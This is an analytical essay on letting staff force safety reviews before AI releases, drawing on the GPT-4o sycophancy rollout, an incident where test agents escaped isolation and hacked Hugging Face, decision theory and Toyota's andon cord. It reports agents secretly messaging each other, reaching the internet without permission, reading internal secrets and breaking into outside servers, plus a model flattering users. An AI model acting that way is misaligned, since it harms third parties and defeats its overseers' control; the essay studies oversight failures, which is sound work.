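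OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model told them the idea had potential. By Sunday the company agreed something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

Several training changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. None of OpenAI's tests before launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

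The harm from those few days is hard to separate from the harm that other versions did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly fifty cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases cannot all be attributed to HH, which was in general use for less than a week. The version that OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, was also too flattering, by the chief executive's description. OpenAI made GG the default again to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

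OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its process in several ways:

- It now treats problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, and someone must explicitly approve a model's behaviour each time.
- It promised to block launches on the strength of qualitative evidence or rough measurements, even when A/B tests look good.
- It gives hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and is adding tests for sycophancy.
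- It plans to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The promise about qualitative evidence is the most important of these because it addresses the mistake in April. The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest error was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the people who had tried the model. But under the new policy, the same people still decide how much weight to give testers' unease. The policy doesn't specify how many testers must be uneasy, or how strongly, before a launch is delayed, and it gives no tester the power to delay one. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

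Of the three episodes, the GPT-4o launch is where letting any staff member force a review would have had the best chance of helping, because several people had doubts and a good review could have been short. A reviewer could have given HH, the new version, and the older version the same fifty bad business plans and counted how often each one praised them. The decision-makers would then have had a measure of flattery to weigh against the measure of user preference.

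A tester would still have had to file a request, and "it feels off" is hard to put on a form. Requiring a transcript or a test result would have shut out anyone who could not yet identify the fault. If unease alone were enough, someone at triage would have needed to ask what felt wrong, and judging by the Slack channel, the tone team could probably have answered. Even then, a review of one update cannot easily catch a fault that is already in the product. Comparing HH with GG would have shown only that HH was worse, and the sensible response would have been to stay with GG, as OpenAI eventually did.

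### Unauthorised traffic in OpenAI's tests, May to July 2026

The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in concerned the training and testing of research models that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and had cut many of them off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign that the agents were getting round these limits came on 12 May, when one left a message for others.

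In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging such messages and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's published summary does not identify whom the team told. According to the summary, the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why their messages mattered.

Other staff had another chance to stop the test on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert and responders traced the suspicious activity to the agents. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. According to Not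 For Private Gain, the tests resumed on 7 July.

By the following day the agents had a new way to communicate, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face. Sabin reported that they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI. Another alert on 19 July led to a wider investigation, which the next day connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers only then understood what they had seen in May.

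OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in a blog post the same day that they *should* have. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. On 27 June, the test kept running because the responders saw no need to stop it. When the most serious automated alerts go off, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

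Outsiders have checked only part of these events. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The team's observation in May and the alert in June came before those dates. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel, also studied the incident in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, but it drew on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The evidence of what staff knew before July therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

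A rule that applied only to releases would not have helped here, because there was no release to hold. If the rule had also covered training and testing, the team could have forced a review in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Reviewers could have found evidence then, because the agents had been leaving messages for two weeks. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. A person who acted on the May observation would have gained far more time.

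But nobody seems to have found the observation alarming enough to stop work. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". People who see odd behaviour every week get used to it. The on-call staff in June had the authority to stop the test, since they considered doing so and decided against it. Letting any staff member force a review would have helped then only if a colleague had disagreed with that decision and used the power to have someone else take a second look.

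The restart in July was probably the best opportunity to force a review. The service had just failed and the tests had already stopped, so another day or two of checking would have caused relatively little disruption. Anyone on the May team who heard about the restart could have forced a review of it and told the people in charge what the agents had been doing. Even a May review that wrongly found nothing serious might have helped in July if it had left a written finding for the responders to look up.

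### Why the known failures are a biased sample

All three episodes became public because something went badly wrong or because unhappy staff talked to reporters. Cases where a tester thought a model felt odd and turned out to be mistaken may be common, but nobody publishes post-mortems about them. After the GPT-4o episode, a researcher wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that weird models come up often in AI development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. He estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. With that many signals, some will look bad even before a good launch, and he wrote that relying on a tester's judgement "feels risky".

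The sample also omits warnings that companies heeded, and including them would make gatekeepers look better. In 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena but judged it too risky to release, three people with knowledge of the process told the *Times*. Some of the pressure to launch came from staff. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes how two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed Google to make a chatbot available outside the company, and how executives repeatedly turned them down. Nobody knows whether Google's caution prevented harm or only gave OpenAI a head start. The two times OpenAI's board committee formally delayed a model are just as hard to judge, because the public knows little about when or why it did so.

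OpenAI staff may also have influenced a decision without any power to force a review. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested how its technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. The two companies eventually stopped working together, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not establish that the staff's warnings were the reason.

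Some warnings are never proved right or wrong. About ten months before the Bard launch, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned that a planned chatbot could degrade critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of modern society. Microsoft released it in February 2023 as part of its search engine, Bing. Those fears may yet prove justified, but reviewers could not have tested them in five days or even five months. A forced review suits narrower claims, such as a claim that a chatbot gives lethal advice to divers.

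The people who talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff either. Bloomberg relied on 18 current and former Google workers, and some of the most critical had left after disputes with the company. Internal documents support parts of their account, but people tend to remember their own warnings as clearer than they were, especially once events have proved them right. This is one reason to take seriously OpenAI's less flattering account of its testers' doubts, in which they sensed something was off but did not name the problem.

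OpenAI could collect the missing evidence with fairly little effort. Its testers already try each new model before launch, so the company could record every tester's verdict before anyone decides whether to release the model, then check three months later how the launch turned out. The record would include the uneasy testers who were wrong as well as those who were right, and would give some idea of how much delay their unease justifies.

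## How the number of people who can trigger a review changes the errors

Even with such a record, a company would have to decide how many people can trigger a review, which means trading missed problems against false alarms. Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms that choose between investment projects.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

People who judge projects reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how organizing these judges differently affects a firm's mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one person's approval is enough.

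Suppose each of two managers independently approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If both must approve a project (a hierarchy), the firm accepts 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones. If either can approve it alone (a polyarchy), the firm accepts 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones. Requiring a second approval reduces the number of bad projects accepted but increases the number of good ones rejected, even though the managers' judgment is the same.

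Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to any number of people. If each person approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy of n people accepts it with probability p^n and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Committees, which accept a project if at least k of their n members approve, fall in between.

An open trigger follows the same rule as a hierarchy, although it sounds like the opposite. A release goes ahead without review only if everyone who could trigger one lets it pass. An open trigger is faster, because staff who try a model in the course of their own work all look at it at once, as committee members do, while each level of a hierarchy waits for the one below.

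Sah and Stiglitz also found that a committee facing worse projects should require more approvals. The right number depends on how the expected loss from bad projects compares with the expected gain from good ones. If 5% of releases are bad, the two are equal when a bad release does 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. The further the harm rises above that, the stronger the case for a strict rule.

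### Twenty people and two hundred

If any of n people can trigger a review, and each independently flags a release with probability p, the probability that nobody flags it is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one person triggers a review is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 releases, 50 are bad, meaning they contain a harmful problem. Each person flags a bad release with probability 0.10 and a good one with probability 0.01. These probabilities are invented, though hospitals have measured false alarm rates for a similar trigger in heart attack care.

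| People who can trigger a review | Bad releases that someone flags | Good releases that someone flags | Reviews per 1,000 releases | Share of triggers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 15 | 34% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 67 | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 217 | 20% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 425 | 12% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 87% | 873 | 6% |

With 20 people, someone flags 44 of the 50 bad releases and 173 of the 950 good ones, so about one in five flagged releases is bad. With 200 people, someone flags nearly every bad release but also 823 good ones, so only about one in 17 flagged releases is bad. Going from 20 people to 200 adds 656 reviews and catches about six more bad releases, or about 108 extra reviews for each additional bad release caught.

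A company could instead wait until several people flag the same release. If it required two flags from the 20 people, it would review 61% of the bad releases and fewer than 2% of the good ones, and about two in three reviews would concern a bad release. If it required five flags from 200 people, it would still review nearly every bad release but only 5% of the good ones. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's result that as a committee grows, the number of approvals it requires should rise by less than the number of members, which means a larger committee should require more objections to block a proposal.

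But the arithmetic assumes that everyone is equally likely to notice a fault. Mira noticed the dangerous chemistry answers because her work involved long conversations with customers. Nobody else had seen them, so she couldn't have triggered a review under a rule requiring two flags. Such a rule can also discourage people who are right. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) describes someone whose information persuades her that a goal is worth reaching, but also that others don't intend to act, which would make her own effort useless. A person who can trigger a review alone doesn't have to guess what her colleagues will do. The company can still count flags when deciding how thorough a review should be.

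### When staff see the same things

Colleagues rarely judge independently, because they read the same test results and tend to try the same kinds of question. Suppose half of the bad releases have a fault that nobody on the staff could encounter in ordinary use, perhaps because it appears only in a language none of them speaks. Each person flags each of the other bad releases with probability 0.20, so the average is still 0.10. The chance that at least one of 20 people flags a bad release is now 49% instead of 88%, and with 200 people it is 50%. False alarms are as common as before, so with 20 people only about one trigger in eight is right.

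Under those conditions, the company gains almost nothing by adding more people who miss the same problems. It would do better to add a few who use the model differently, such as contractors, outside assessors or speakers of other languages.

Shared information also reduces false alarms. Suppose one good release in ten has a trait that looks worrying but is harmless. Each person flags such a release with probability 0.10 and never flags any other good release, so each person's average chance of flagging a good release is again 0.01. Two hundred people then flag 10% of good releases instead of 87%, because many of them worry about the same thing and one review can address their concerns. So 87% is probably too high for a company whose staff talk to each other. But talking can also spread mistakes. If Mira's colleagues hear that the filter "probably" covers her problem, they may stop looking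 for it.

### When a review is worth the delay

A review pays for itself, on average, when

q × d × L > C,

where q is the chance that the concern is right, d is the chance that the review finds the fault, L is the loss the company avoids by acting on the finding, and C is the cost of the delay, including the reviewers' time.

Suppose reviewers find 70% of faults. With 20 people able to trigger a review, q is about 0.20, so the average review is worthwhile if the loss avoided by catching a fault is more than seven times the loss from the delay. With 200 people, it has to be about 25 times as large. That average overstates the value of the wider rule, because it includes the bad releases that the first 20 people would have flagged anyway. The 656 additional reviews are worthwhile only if the loss avoided is more than about 150 times the loss from the delay. A company might reasonably accept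 these extra reviews before publishing a model's weights, but not before changing a chatbot's tone, which it can reverse in a day.

L also depends on who decides whether to release the model. If an executive intends to launch regardless of what the reviewers find, even a good review avoids no loss. This may have been the case at Google before it launched Bard.

Review fatigue can also cancel the benefit of letting more people trigger a review. In the example, reviewers find about 31 faults per 1,000 releases when 20 people can trigger a review, and 35 when 200 can. But if fatigue lowers their success rate from 70% to less than about 61%, they find fewer faults with 200 people than with 20, even though they do four times as many reviews.

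### What triage saves and what it lets through

Suppose a duty reviewer spends half a day on triage for each flagged release. She sends 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones to a full review, which takes five days. With 20 people able to trigger a review, the number of full reviews per 1,000 releases falls from 217 to 74, and more than half of those are now of bad releases. The total delay, including triage, falls from 1,085 days to about 480.

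But triage also lets about four more bad releases go out without a full review, which would have found the fault in three of them. Triage is therefore worthwhile unless one such fault harms the company more than about 200 days of delay would.

Triage helps less than one might expect when very many people can trigger a review. With 200 people, the duty reviewer makes 873 quick checks and sends 210 releases to full review, 45 of them bad. Without triage, 20 people would trigger 217 full reviews, including 44 of bad releases. The extra 180 people and the quick checks bring only one more bad release to full review. Triage would work better if the duty reviewer considered how many people had flagged each release.

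The person who does triage also takes over part of the gatekeeper's power, because she decides which concerns get a full review. If she reports to the manager of the launch, staff can no longer force a review and can only advise. The company can check her judgement by sending a random sample of the concerns she dismissed for full review. It could then estimate the share of good warnings she dismisses and use that in place of the 10% in this example.

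### When each person can leave it to someone else

This section has so far assumed that each person triggers a review with a fixed probability. But people who notice a danger may also decide to let somebody else report it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, but each member would rather someone else volunteered.

Each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. A person who acts therefore gets b − c. A person who waits gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 people acts, and nothing otherwise.

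Suppose everyone stays silent with the same probability, s. The chance that all the others stay silent is s^(n−1), so waiting is worth b × (1 − s^(n−1)) on average. If waiting were worth more than acting, everyone would wait, and if it were worth less, everyone would act. The only stable case with everyone behaving alike is the one where the two are equal:

b − c = b × (1 − s^(n−1)), so s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

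The chance that all n people stay silent is s^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the downside of acting is 0.3 of the benefit, each of two people acts with probability 0.70, and the chance that nobody acts is 9%. With twenty people, each acts with probability of about 0.06, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 28%. However large the group, that chance never exceeds 30%, the ratio of downside to benefit. If the company lowers the ratio to 0.05, the chance that none of the twenty acts falls to about 4%. In this model, making it safer to speak up therefore helps far more than changing how many people may do so.

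n is the number of people who have spotted the problem, which may be far smaller than the number the rule covers. Suppose the 10% in the earlier example is each person's chance of spotting a bad release, and those who spot it know how many others have. If the rule covers 200 people, about 20 spot the problem, and with a cost ratio of 0.3 someone flags it about 72% of the time. If the rule covers only 20 people, someone flags it about 79% of the time, even though sometimes none of them spots it. In theory, extending the rule to more people could let more bad releases through.

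*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments confirm this theory's prediction that each person is less likely to act in a larger group, but typically not its prediction that the group is less likely to produce a volunteer. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Goeree, Holt and Smith found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. They could explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random, so somebody in a large group is likely to act even if most people calculate that they should wait.

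In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups. She had 648 people play the game once, with a benefit of €10 each and a cost of €5 or €8 to anyone who volunteered. At the lower cost, 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer, compared with 41% at the higher cost. Every group of 15 or more had at least one, although the theory predicts that nearly half of such groups would have none at the lower cost and about four in five at the higher. She had only two groups of 39 and two of about 100, so the evidence for the largest sizes is limited. The higher cost discouraged volunteers only in the groups of three, which does not fit well with the idea that lowering the cost matters most.

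Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 online workers to classify comments, partly to identify hate speech. They then offered every member of a team a bonus if at least one of them did a second round. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers were more likely to volunteer if they expected a colleague to, perhaps because they didn't want to seem selfish. When the researchers told other workers that the second round served no further purpose, team size did affect how many volunteered. Safety staff presumably think their work has a purpose, so they may behave more like the first group.

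Whether a larger group helps may depend on what most people would do alone. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) found that a group is less likely than one person alone to produce the good outcome if most people would do the right thing, but more likely if most would not. So a company whose staff are mostly too worried to request a review has more to gain from letting any of them force one than a company whose staff speak up readily.

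Letting more people trigger a review need not mean a longer wait for one either. In another experiment, reported in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* (Campos-Mercade), individuals helped later and less often when others could help too, but the person in need got help sooner and more often in larger groups. *Revisiting the Bystander Effect* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern with gifts of money. Each person gave less when others could give, but the recipient ended up better off.

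None of these volunteers risked a job. A known cost of €8 is very different from an unknown chance of losing a career, and studies in hospitals have measured how often staff stayed silent when they were entitled to call for help. A company might try to reduce the risk by letting everyone raise concerns anonymously and asking only one person to put their name to the case. Bergstrom (2012) analysed a game like this in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, where only one of the anonymous volunteers has to do the work. In theory, the chance that nobody volunteers still rises with group size.

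### Why large numbers make a veto riskier than a review

If each of the 20 people had a veto, the company would block 18% of its good releases. With 200 people, it would block 87%. A forced review would only delay the same releases by a few days. But people may use a veto differently from the power to force a review, because they know a veto would block the release.

A release that 20 people can each veto needs unanimous approval, as a conviction does in many jury trials. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that unanimity can fail to protect innocent defendants when jurors vote strategically, even though a single juror can prevent a conviction. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that the other eleven have probably seen good evidence, and vote to convict despite her own doubts.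 If the others reason the same way, their votes no longer reveal what they believe. In the model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

In the release example, one person's concern, taken alone, is right about 34% of the time. If she learns that 19 colleagues looked at the same release and none was worried, the chance that she is right falls to 8%. A veto would then stop a good release more than nine times in ten, so she and anyone else with a private doubt have good reason to keep quiet. Sah and Stiglitz had considered whether strategic reasoning would undermine their results. They found that people would follow their own judgement under any approval rule if each approved at least half of the good projects and at most half of the bad. The staff in this example don't meet that condition, because each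 lets 90% of bad releases pass.

The same 8% chance that the model is faulty applies to someone deciding whether to force a review, because her request matters only if nobody else makes one. But if she is wrong, the release is delayed by a few days, not cancelled. If reviewers find 70% of faults, her request is worth making when the loss from releasing a faulty model would be more than about 18 times the loss from the delay. She also doesn't have to decide whether her evidence outweighs her colleagues' silence, because the reviewers will collect more evidence.

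*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), a reply to the jury model, supports this distinction. It extends the model to include mistrials and communication between jurors. Under certain conditions, jurors in the extended model do best to vote honestly, and unanimity works better than any other rule. A forced review is somewhat similar, because people share evidence and one person's doubt leads to a second look instead of a final verdict.

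Strategic voters may use a veto too little. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described how people who trust their own judgement use such powers too much. When several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides for everyone, even if they all want the common good. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any one person can spoil a project, except that the most pessimistic person decides.

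In the model, each person's estimate of a release's value equals the true value plus a random error. If a release is worth one standard deviation of that error, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it harmful. With four people, the chance that at least one thinks so is about half. A careful veto-holder would therefore ask for stronger evidence as the group grows, much as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks an item is worth because the highest bidder has usually overestimated it.

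Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their evidence before acting, or leave the decision to the group or to one of its members. Even letting the tallest person decide works well in their model, because the outcome then no longer depends on whoever makes the most extreme error. A forced review uses both remedies, since the most worried person can only trigger the review, the reviewers pool the evidence, and an executive makes the decision.

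Having fewer people act alone is not always better. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong, so deferring to those colleagues would have kept the papers secret. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They also accept that when other pressures discourage people from acting, the curse can bring the number of lone actions closer to the right level. At an AI company where staff fear for their jobs, a few excess reviews triggered by the most worried employees may only offset the reviews that others are afraid to request.

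## Toyota's andon cord and its copies at General Motors and Virginia Mason

Toyota lets every worker on its assembly lines raise an alarm, which is practical because most alarms don't delay production. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights the workstation's number on an overhead board. The cord is named after andon, a Japanese word for lamp.

The idea behind the andon cord is older than Toyota's cars. *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line* (Kim, 2005) traces it to an automatic loom that Toyota's parent company, a textile firm, developed early in the twentieth century. The loom stopped itself whenever a thread snapped, so it didn't keep weaving faulty cloth.

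### From a pull to a stop

People often describe the cord as an emergency brake. Rosenbacke and colleagues, for example, write that any worker can use it to stop the whole factory. The procedure is gentler than that:

1. The worker pulls the cord. The lamp lights and a tune plays, but the line keeps moving.
2. A team leader hurries over before the work cycle ends. The cycle is the time each worker has for one car, which is about a minute.
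3. The two of them fix the problem or contain it.
4. If they finish before the car reaches a fixed position on the floor, the lamp goes back to green and the line never stops.
5. If they don't, the line stops when the car gets there.
6. Staff then look for the cause, so that the same problem doesn't return.

Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) gives the company's two reasons for stopping the line only at a fixed position. The supervisor has time to solve the problem first, and the workstations stay in step if the line does halt. An instant stop would catch many workers halfway through a job. Lean Blog reports that workers and team leaders handle most problems without the line stopping.

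The procedure depends on someone being free to help when a worker pulls the cord. Flinchbaugh's *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, written for engineering students at MIT, describes a Toyota-style factory where each team leader supports six to ten workers. To limit how far a stop can spread, the factory divides the line into segments of 20 to 40 workstations, with a buffer of finished work between segments. In the example, the buffer holds 15 cars and each car takes 103 seconds, so a full buffer would keep the next segment busy for about 25 minutes while the one before it stood still. The earlier segment also runs 3% faster than the later one, which helps it catch up.

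These arrangements cost money because buffers take up space and tie up unfinished cars, and team leaders waiting for a call are not doing assembly work. Even with these measures, Flinchbaugh's factory loses 8% of its possible output because the last segment sometimes runs out of cars.

Accounts differ on who decides to stop the line. Flinchbaugh writes that the team leader decides. In Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), the line stops at the fixed position unless someone has solved the problem. The difference matters most when nobody answers a call for help, because the line keeps running if the leader has to order the stop but halts if the stop is automatic.

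### How often workers pull the cord

The best-known count comes from a BBC report, *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007). It reported that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Schifferes attributed the gap to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

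Gemba Academy, which teaches Toyota's methods, reports a count more than ten times the BBC's. Citing Toyota's virtual tour, it says workers in Kentucky pulled the cord 5,000 times a day, when the plant built 2,000 vehicles a day. The two figures may cover different years or different parts of the plant, but on either count workers pull the cord routinely. The Lean Enterprise Institute says that workers on a single segment are likely to pull it at least once an hour, and that companies copying the system often mistakenly reserve the cord for real emergencies.

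Counts of stops are harder to find. Flinchbaugh assumes that one signal stops the line for every 550 completed jobs, based on Toyota data in a Harvard Business School case. He asks his students whether it is fair to assume the same rate for another carmaker, since it reflects how few problems Toyota's workers run into and how quickly they solve them.

The Dearborn comparison is striking, but Schifferes doesn't give the size of the two workforces or the number of defects that left each plant, so we can't tell from his figures how many faults Ford's workers let through. Still, it is hard to believe that a new truck plant had only two problems a week worth checking.

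Ford copied the design of the andon system as well as the equipment, but its workers still hardly used the cord. According to Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), the company worked with former Georgetown staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and created a team leader role so that someone could answer the calls.

### When stopping beats repairing later

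A carmaker can also let a faulty car continue down the line and repair it at the end. *An analysis of line-stop strategy in just-in-time manufacturing* (Shin and Min, 1995) compared the total costs of the two approaches in a model and found that stopping the line cost less.

Li and Blumenfeld, who worked at General Motors, studied output instead of cost. They developed formulas for the number of good cars produced by a line with an andon cord, first in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* (2005) and then in a journal article, *Quantitative analysis of a transfer production line with Andon* (2006). Repair time is the deciding variable. When repairs are short, stopping the line to solve the problem yields more good cars than letting it run.

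A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose a line finishes one car every t minutes, a share d of the cars have a problem, and each stop lasts R minutes on average. If the line never stops, it produces (1 − d)/t good cars a minute. If it stops for every problem, all the cars are good, but each takes t + dR minutes on average, so the line produces 1/(t + dR) good cars a minute. Stopping is better when

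R < t/(1 − d).

With a one-minute cycle and problems in 2% of cars, a stop has to be shorter than about 61 seconds, so by that standard a line should hardly ever stop.

The team leader changes the result. If u is the share of problems that the leader can't solve before the fixed position, only those problems cost any time, and the condition becomes

u × R < t/(1 − d).

If the leader solves nine problems out of ten in time, the remaining stops can last about ten minutes each and the line still saves more time than it loses. A company that gives its workers a cord but no one to answer it therefore loses more time to stops.

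This calculation somewhat overstates the value of stopping the line because it counts a faulty car as a total loss, when the company could repair it later at some expense. It also assumes that each fault affects only one car, which understates the value of stopping when a fault repeats. If a badly set tool would spoil the next 30 cars before anyone traced it, a stop of almost half an hour would be worthwhile.

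### Random faults and repeating faults

Kim, whose doctoral research had funding from General Motors, Ford and Peugeot-Citroën, argued that enthusiasts for Toyota's methods overlook the difference between random and persistent faults. After a random fault, such as a flaw in one piece of raw material, the next part will probably be fine, so stopping the machine loses working time and prevents nothing. A persistent fault, such as a broken tool, spoils every later part until someone repairs it. Toyota's loom dealt with a persistent fault, since a snapped thread stays broken until someone mends it.

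Most real machines produce both isolated bad parts and unbroken runs of them, and a single bad part doesn't show whether a run has begun. Kim modelled a machine that makes a few bad parts when it is in good order and only bad parts once it has slipped out of adjustment. He compared stopping the machine after one bad part with stopping it after two in a row.

In his main example, stopping after one bad part gave more output only if the machine, when in good order, made good parts at least 99.7% of the time. By his figures, the machine slips out of adjustment about ten times in every 1,000 cycles, and at 99.7% it also makes about three random bad parts, so roughly three stops in four are justified. At 98%, it would make about 20 random bad parts, and only one stop in three would be justified. Waiting for a second bad part would raise that share to about 96% but would spoil one more part each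 time.

The case for stopping at once was also stronger when repairs were quick or the machine often slipped out of adjustment, though both mattered less than the rate of random faults. Kim concluded that Toyota's rule is probably close to the best for Toyota, whose machines make good parts more than 99.99% of the time. He assumed that inspectors never make mistakes. When they do, a single bad result is weaker evidence, so the case for stopping immediately is weaker too.

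The cord works well at Toyota partly because Toyota had already removed most of the random faults. A factory with sloppier processes would get many more needless stops from the same rule, and its managers might reasonably conclude the cord was a nuisance.

### NUMMI and General Motors' other plants

General Motors got a chance to learn Toyota's system firsthand in 1984, when it reopened a closed factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with Toyota called New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. The old factory was known for strikes, absenteeism and poor quality, and NUMMI rehired many of its workers.

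John Shook, who helped Toyota set up the venture, wrote in *How to Change a Culture* (*MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2010) that absenteeism fell from about 20% to about 2%, and that the plant went from General Motors' worst quality to its best within a year. He also recalled that General Motors managers doubted it was wise to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota's people replied that they meant to give them an *obligation* to stop it whenever they found a problem.

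When pulling the cord is a duty rather than a right, the person who pulls it is doing their job, and colleagues have less reason to ask why they chose to cause trouble. The awkward questions go instead to anyone who saw the fault and let it pass.

Shook was part of the project and may remember it favorably. NUMMI introduced the cord together with teamwork, new training and a promise to protect jobs, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord alone. But NUMMI showed that American car workers, including ones with a history of bitter disputes with their managers, would use the system under the right conditions, which rules out one explanation for failures elsewhere.

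General Motors struggled to create those conditions in its other plants. Managers there were judged on the number of cars they produced, so a stopped line counted against them. Workers were afraid to pull the cord, and when they did, help often didn't come. The line then stayed stopped for longer, which angered managers and made workers more afraid to pull the cord again.

Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes the same pattern in companies generally. They tell employees to stop when something is wrong, but keep supervisors busy with production, reports and meetings, and treat every interruption as a missed target. The cord and lamp still work, but people stop using them. Graban (2024), in *Psychological Safety*, says that companies can easily copy the cord, but not the behaviour that makes people willing to pull it.

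General Motors eventually nearly caught up on efficiency. Schifferes reported that in 1998 it needed 50% more hours than Toyota to build a car, but by 2006 it needed 33 hours to Toyota's 29. By then, about 90% of its 178 plants had adopted a common manufacturing system modelled on Toyota's. James Womack, an adviser on these methods, thought Toyota was still ahead in how it approached problems. General Motors had also cut its American blue-collar workforce by 80% since 1985, and people who have seen most of their colleagues lose their jobs have good reason not to draw attention to themselves.

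Leaders who are responsible for launch dates at an AI developer are in much the same position as those plant managers. If a hold counts against the head of a product, staff will notice, whatever they have been promised in writing.

### Patient Safety Alerts at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adapted the cord for medicine in 2002. Furman and Caplan described its Patient Safety Alert system in a 2007 article in the *Joint Commission Journal on Quality and Patient Safety*. As at NUMMI, staff have a duty to raise the alarm. Anyone on staff who comes across a situation likely to harm a patient must report it immediately and stop any activity that could cause further harm.

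Staff can report at any hour through a hotline. An alert stops the dangerous activity, not the whole ward or hospital, and may mean taking a piece of equipment out of use. If the danger lies in how a colleague practises, the hospital can stop that person from working until it has resolved the problem. This is harsher than anything a car worker faces when the cord is pulled, and it makes an alert about a person much harder to raise than one about a pump.

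Use of the system grew slowly at first and then very fast. Staff made an average of 3 reports a month in 2002 and 285 a month in 2006, and had made 6,112 in total by the end of 2006. Nurses made 44% of them, support staff without clinical duties 23%, managers 20% and doctors 8%. Early reports took months to resolve, but the hospital later processed most reports within 24 hours.

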